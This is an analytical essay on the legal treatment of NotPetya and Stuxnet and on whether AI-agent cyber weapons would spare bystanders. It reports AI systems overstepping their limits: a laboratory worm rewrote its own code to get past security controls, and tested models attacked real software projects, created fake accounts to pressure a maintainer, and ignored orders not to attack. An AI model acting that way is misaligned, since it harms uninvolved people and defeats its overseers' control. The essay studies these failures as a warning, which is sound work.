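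In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers with computer fraud and other crimes under American law over a series of hacks. Matt Olney of Talos counted seven incidents, including NotPetya, in an interview for CyberWire's *Following DOJ indictment, a look back on NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer research*.

No state had formally called NotPetya a breach of international law when Kaminska and colleagues wrote in 2021, and none appears to have done so since. The British Foreign Office did, however, speak of a "new era of warfare", as quoted by Meyer (2018) in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*.

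Governments did have a legal argument available. *The NotPetya cyber operation as a case study of international law* (Schmitt and Biller, 2017) set it out two weeks after NotPetya struck. Schmitt was the Tallinn Manual's lead author, and Biller was a US Air Force lawyer. According to the summary in CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*, they argued that NotPetya was too small to count as a use of force on its own. But Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict, so if Russia was responsible, the law of war applied to NotPetya. If wiping the data also counted as an "attack" under that law, hitting banks, media companies and hospitals was a war crime.

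The last condition is the weak one. Biller told CyberScoop that lawyers disagree about operations that permanently disable a system, and that they disagree more when the loss is temporary.

Biller also said of self-replicating malware, "You have no control", and cited NotPetya's spread to other countries as proof. The Dutch government similarly wrote, in UN talks on cyber security, that those who launch such operations cannot control them afterwards. Both statements are too broad, because Stuxnet's targeting check limited which systems it damaged.

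A criminal court would have to rule on intent. According to the first ICC Forum comment, the International Criminal Court could prosecute NotPetya's makers because Ukraine has accepted its jurisdiction over war crimes committed there since February 2014. In another comment there, Jordan Murphy replies in effect that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent and knowledge, since a defendant could claim that the software departed from the plan in a way nobody could foresee. The history of VPN break-ins would weaken that defence. No international prosecution over NotPetya appears to have followed.

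Kaminska and colleagues propose a norm that avoids both the legal threshold and the question of motive. States would make a commitment, not legally binding, to design cyber operations that do not cause indiscriminate damage. The norm would apply outside armed conflict and would treat destroyed data as damage. A state would review each design before launch, because an automated worm's design determines how it behaves once released. If the worm were later discovered, other states could examine the code and object. Negligence and coding errors would count as breaches, so NotPetya would break the norm even if its spread was an accident.

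The paper's favourable verdict on Stuxnet is hard to reconcile with its rule on negligence. The rule's wording covers indiscriminate *spread*, and Kaspersky blamed errors and design flaws for some of Stuxnet's spread. Stuxnet passes only if the rule is about damage alone, which is how the paper defines it elsewhere.

A larger weakness is that the norm, unlike the law of war, does not distinguish military targets from civilian ones. It requires only that the designers aim the payload at a particular system. If NotPetya's makers had added a check that released the payload only at Ukrainian organisations, most of the foreign victims would have escaped and Russia could have argued that it had complied with the norm, but the worm would still have wiped the computers of hospitals in Kyiv.

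## Do the two cases carry over to weapons directed by AI?

Stuxnet and NotPetya both followed fixed code. Stuxnet was restrained because people who had studied Natanz wrote what they knew into its targeting check before release. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out a long task. It chooses its steps after release, so nobody can list in advance everything it must not do. This is the main reason to doubt that Stuxnet is a guide to weapons directed by AI.

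Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, compare the traditional tools and AI agents that security testers use to break into clients' systems. The maker of a traditional tool can list its possible actions, and the user's settings limit where it acts. An agent's actions come from a model whose output varies from run to run and is hard to explain even afterwards. Someone may replace the model with a newer one that gets around safeguards the toolmaker tested on the old one. Outsiders can also redirect an agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads, which would not have worked on Stuxnet.

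Testing an agent is also less informative. A successful test of Stuxnet was good evidence that it would work at Natanz, because the same code would follow the same rules there. A test of an agent shows only some of the things it might do.

### The case for better restraint

However, an agent could examine its surroundings and hold back where a fixed worm could not. At a second plant with the same equipment as Natanz, it might read documents on the network, learn that the plant was unrelated, and stop. An agent following NotPetya's route might notice that it had left Ukraine or reached a hospital.

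A weapon directed by AI might also infect fewer computers than Stuxnet did on the way to its target, because it could use what it learned from each machine to choose the next.

All this assumes that the attacker wants to limit the damage. NotPetya's makers left out even a crude check that a machine was in Ukraine, so a better ability to select targets would not have helped unless they had chosen to use it.

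In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, Haataja (2024) argues that the effects of offensive operations are generally foreseeable, because states often develop software for a particular operation and know where they will use it. They can therefore design it to comply with the law. He is more worried about software that strikes back automatically, which would have to work out who was attacking and whether force was a lawful reply.

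Haataja's argument applies well to Stuxnet but less well to AI weapons. It relies on the attacker knowing the target in advance, which makes the effects foreseeable, and much of the appeal of an AI agent is that it can work without that knowledge. Haataja largely concedes this when he imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that is told to disrupt the centrifuge computers at Natanz and left to choose the method. He thinks such a weapon would be more likely to have unintended effects. The state that released it would still be responsible if those effects amounted to a use of force or a breach of sovereignty in another country, since neither rule depends on intent. He recommends rigorous testing, limits on spread and a time after which the software erases itself, which resemble the limits Stuxnet already had.

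### The case for less control

Scharre, who compared Stuxnet to a homing munition, warned about future weapons with more freedom than Stuxnet had. The Dutch government told a UN working group that such cyber operations escape the control of whoever starts them. That claim was too broad for Stuxnet, but it would be closer to the truth for a weapon that chooses its own targets and methods.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes the most alarming version of this argument. Dubber and Lazar expect states to build fully autonomous agents that plan and execute attacks on services such as power and water, because the threat of such attacks gives a state leverage over its rivals. A small state might also want a weapon that would retaliate by itself if an enemy killed its leaders or cut its communications. Competition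 would push states to deploy these agents before testing them properly.

Dubber and Lazar's other concern is what happens if a state loses control of an AI-directed cyber weapon. Unlike a rogue drone, which eventually runs out of fuel, software can copy itself. If an agent spread copies across many networks, the surviving copies could replace any that defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar admit that running a large model across scattered machines would be slow and difficult, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

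They use NotPetya to answer the objection that AI agents are too fragile to work unsupervised, pointing out that NotPetya and WannaCry together did more than $14 billion of damage with "no adaptive logic". But this shows only that software can do great harm without understanding its surroundings. NotPetya had no particular target to recognise, so it could hardly fail by picking the wrong one. An agent sent to damage only one plant has a much harder job, and a fragile agent might well damage the wrong plant.

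### What has happened since 2021

Many attackers now use AI, though they may still be able to manage without it. The view that they do not need it is out of date, but it was reasonable in 2020 and 2021. NotPetya had done enormous damage without AI, and the language models of the time were of little use for hacking.

Happe and colleagues date the first serious experiments with language models for hacking to 2023. By early 2025, research prototypes matched junior human testers. In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar still considered reliable decision-making at the end of an attack the weakest link. A new generation of models arrived around November 2025, and one prototype's success rate then rose 16- to 25-fold. JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model, followed in July 2026.

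No public case appears to show a state using an AI agent to sabotage one chosen system while sparing others, so the evidence on restraint is indirect.

### Putting numbers on human control

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (October 2026), Nayak, Malik and colleagues tried to measure how much control states had over eleven past operations. They scored each operation from 0 to 1 on five criteria: how well the state understood the weapon, whether it could predict the targets, whether it could override the weapon, whether it had time to intervene, and whether anyone could audit the weapon's actions afterwards. The total score is a weighted average of the five.

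| | Weight | Stuxnet | NotPetya | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Predict | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.100 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.000 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.005 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.210 |

For Stuxnet the sum is 0.150 + 0.1375 + 0.087 + 0.035 + 0.030 = 0.4395. For NotPetya it is 0.050 + 0.0375 + 0.087 + 0.020 + 0.035 = 0.2295. Understanding and prediction account for 0.20 of the 0.21 difference, and override accounts for none of it.

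Nayak and colleagues give Stuxnet and NotPetya the same score for override, 0.29, which is hard to justify. The scoring rules give 0 to a weapon with no way to abort it, and they say that NotPetya had no built-in abort. Stuxnet's copies could at least pass updates to one another. With a 0 for override, NotPetya's total would fall to 0.14.

Neither worm comes near the paper's threshold for adequate control, which is

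(1 − *w*) × π + *w* × (1 − 1/*R*).

Here *w* is the weight on override, 0.30, and π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which the paper sets at 15. The threshold is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 for a wholly civilian target. Stuxnet's total would reach the threshold only if π were below about 0.23, which someone who regarded Natanz as a weapons plant might argue. Even then Stuxnet would fail, because the paper also sets a minimum for each score and Stuxnet falls short of the 0.93 required for override.

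Nayak and colleagues state that the weights, scores and threshold are illustrative, not fitted to data. They also had three instances of a language model score the cases independently. None of the three gave any past operation more than 0.37, so all three put Stuxnet below 0.44. The numbers are best read as a summary of the view that Stuxnet's makers knew much more about what their weapon would do.

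Stuxnet's place in the sample is also doubtful. The paper defines an autonomous cyber weapon as one that selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions against them. People chose Stuxnet's target, and neither it nor NotPetya chose its own actions.

Even so, the scores help show what an attacker would lose by handing decisions to an AI agent. If Stuxnet had NotPetya's scores for understanding and prediction, its total would drop from 0.44 to 0.24. To make up the difference, its override score would have to rise from 0.29 to about 0.96. On the paper's scale, a score that high means that an operator could stop the weapon at almost any moment, which would not be possible with an agent behind an air gap.

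### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm that is the closest thing to an AI-directed NotPetya. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of methods, so defenders can stop it by fixing the flaws it uses. The laboratory worm used a language model to examine each computer and devise an attack for it. The freely available 2025 model was small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor.

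The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and simulated smart devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and nobody guided the worm after launch. On average it took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Individual break-in attempts succeeded 44% of the time, but other copies could try again where one had failed. The worm also used published information to break into machines through flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

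The network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one planted weakness and none ran active defences. In the main runs, the worm's copies also used a shared pool of processors, so those runs did not test whether the worm could set up the model on machines it had captured. The researchers tested this separately, and the worm succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

Guan and colleagues told the worm to take over as many machines as it could, so the experiment did not directly test whether an agent can spare bystanders. It does show that such a worm needs much less advance knowledge of a network than Stuxnet's makers needed of Natanz. The worm saves the attacker the work of learning how to get in, but someone still has to know which machine to damage and what else depends on it.

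Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after an attack or copying attempt failed, sometimes to get past local security controls, although nobody had told it to improve itself. This side result is more troubling for anyone hoping to build a restrained weapon. The researchers concluded that they could not rely on any safeguard within the agent's reach, and they enforced containment from outside the virtual machines.

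Stuxnet's targeting check, spread limit and kill date were inside the worm, and they stayed in force partly because the worm could not edit them. A designer could let an AI agent find a way into the target and leave the release of the payload to a fixed check like Stuxnet's, but the agent would have to be unable to alter the check or do damage by other means. On an enemy's network, the attacker controls nothing outside the agent that could enforce those restrictions.

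The attacker could keep the model on its own servers and, in effect, recall the weapon by switching the model off. But the weapon would need a working connection to those servers, so this method would not suit a target like Natanz. Guan and colleagues' worm was designed to run on processors it had taken over, so its makers could not stop it this way.

### A model that misjudged who was real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally tested whether an agent would hold back after examining its surroundings. It gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a standard hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according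 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. During the run, the model described the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

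In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model's attack. They took the model's own summary of its work just before the attack, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But its attack rate did not fall. Even with 16 additions, it attacked in every run they observed.

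A direct order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The order might have worked better still in the original instructions, where an operator would normally put it. But Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attacked software outside the scope of an AISI test after being told not to.

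These results weaken the optimistic case, which depends on an agent noticing that it has reached the wrong place and stopping for that reason. Mythos 5 could often give the right answer about the maintainer when someone asked, but it didn't act on that answer while pursuing its task. It also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Stuxnet's check was cruder but did not depend on such reasoning. Its payload did not run if a controller's configuration listed 32 of the right frequency converters instead of 33.

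An agent may also act on false information from its own operators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Stuxnet's makers also relied on their knowledge of the target, but a mistake in their description of it would most likely have left the payload idle.

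Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's replays, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often suspected it was being tested. If so, it might still attack in a real operation. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked even in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people.

Because the safeguards were off, the July test does not show how often the publicly sold versions of these models would do the same. That matters less for weapons, because a state that wanted an AI agent to attack computers would have to remove them anyway. More importantly, nobody had trained or prepared Mythos 5 to be a discriminate weapon. A military programme could train a model to keep to a target list and test it for months. AISI's results can't show how well that would work, but they do show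 that a model can be skilled enough to attack a real software project and still fail to leave bystanders alone.
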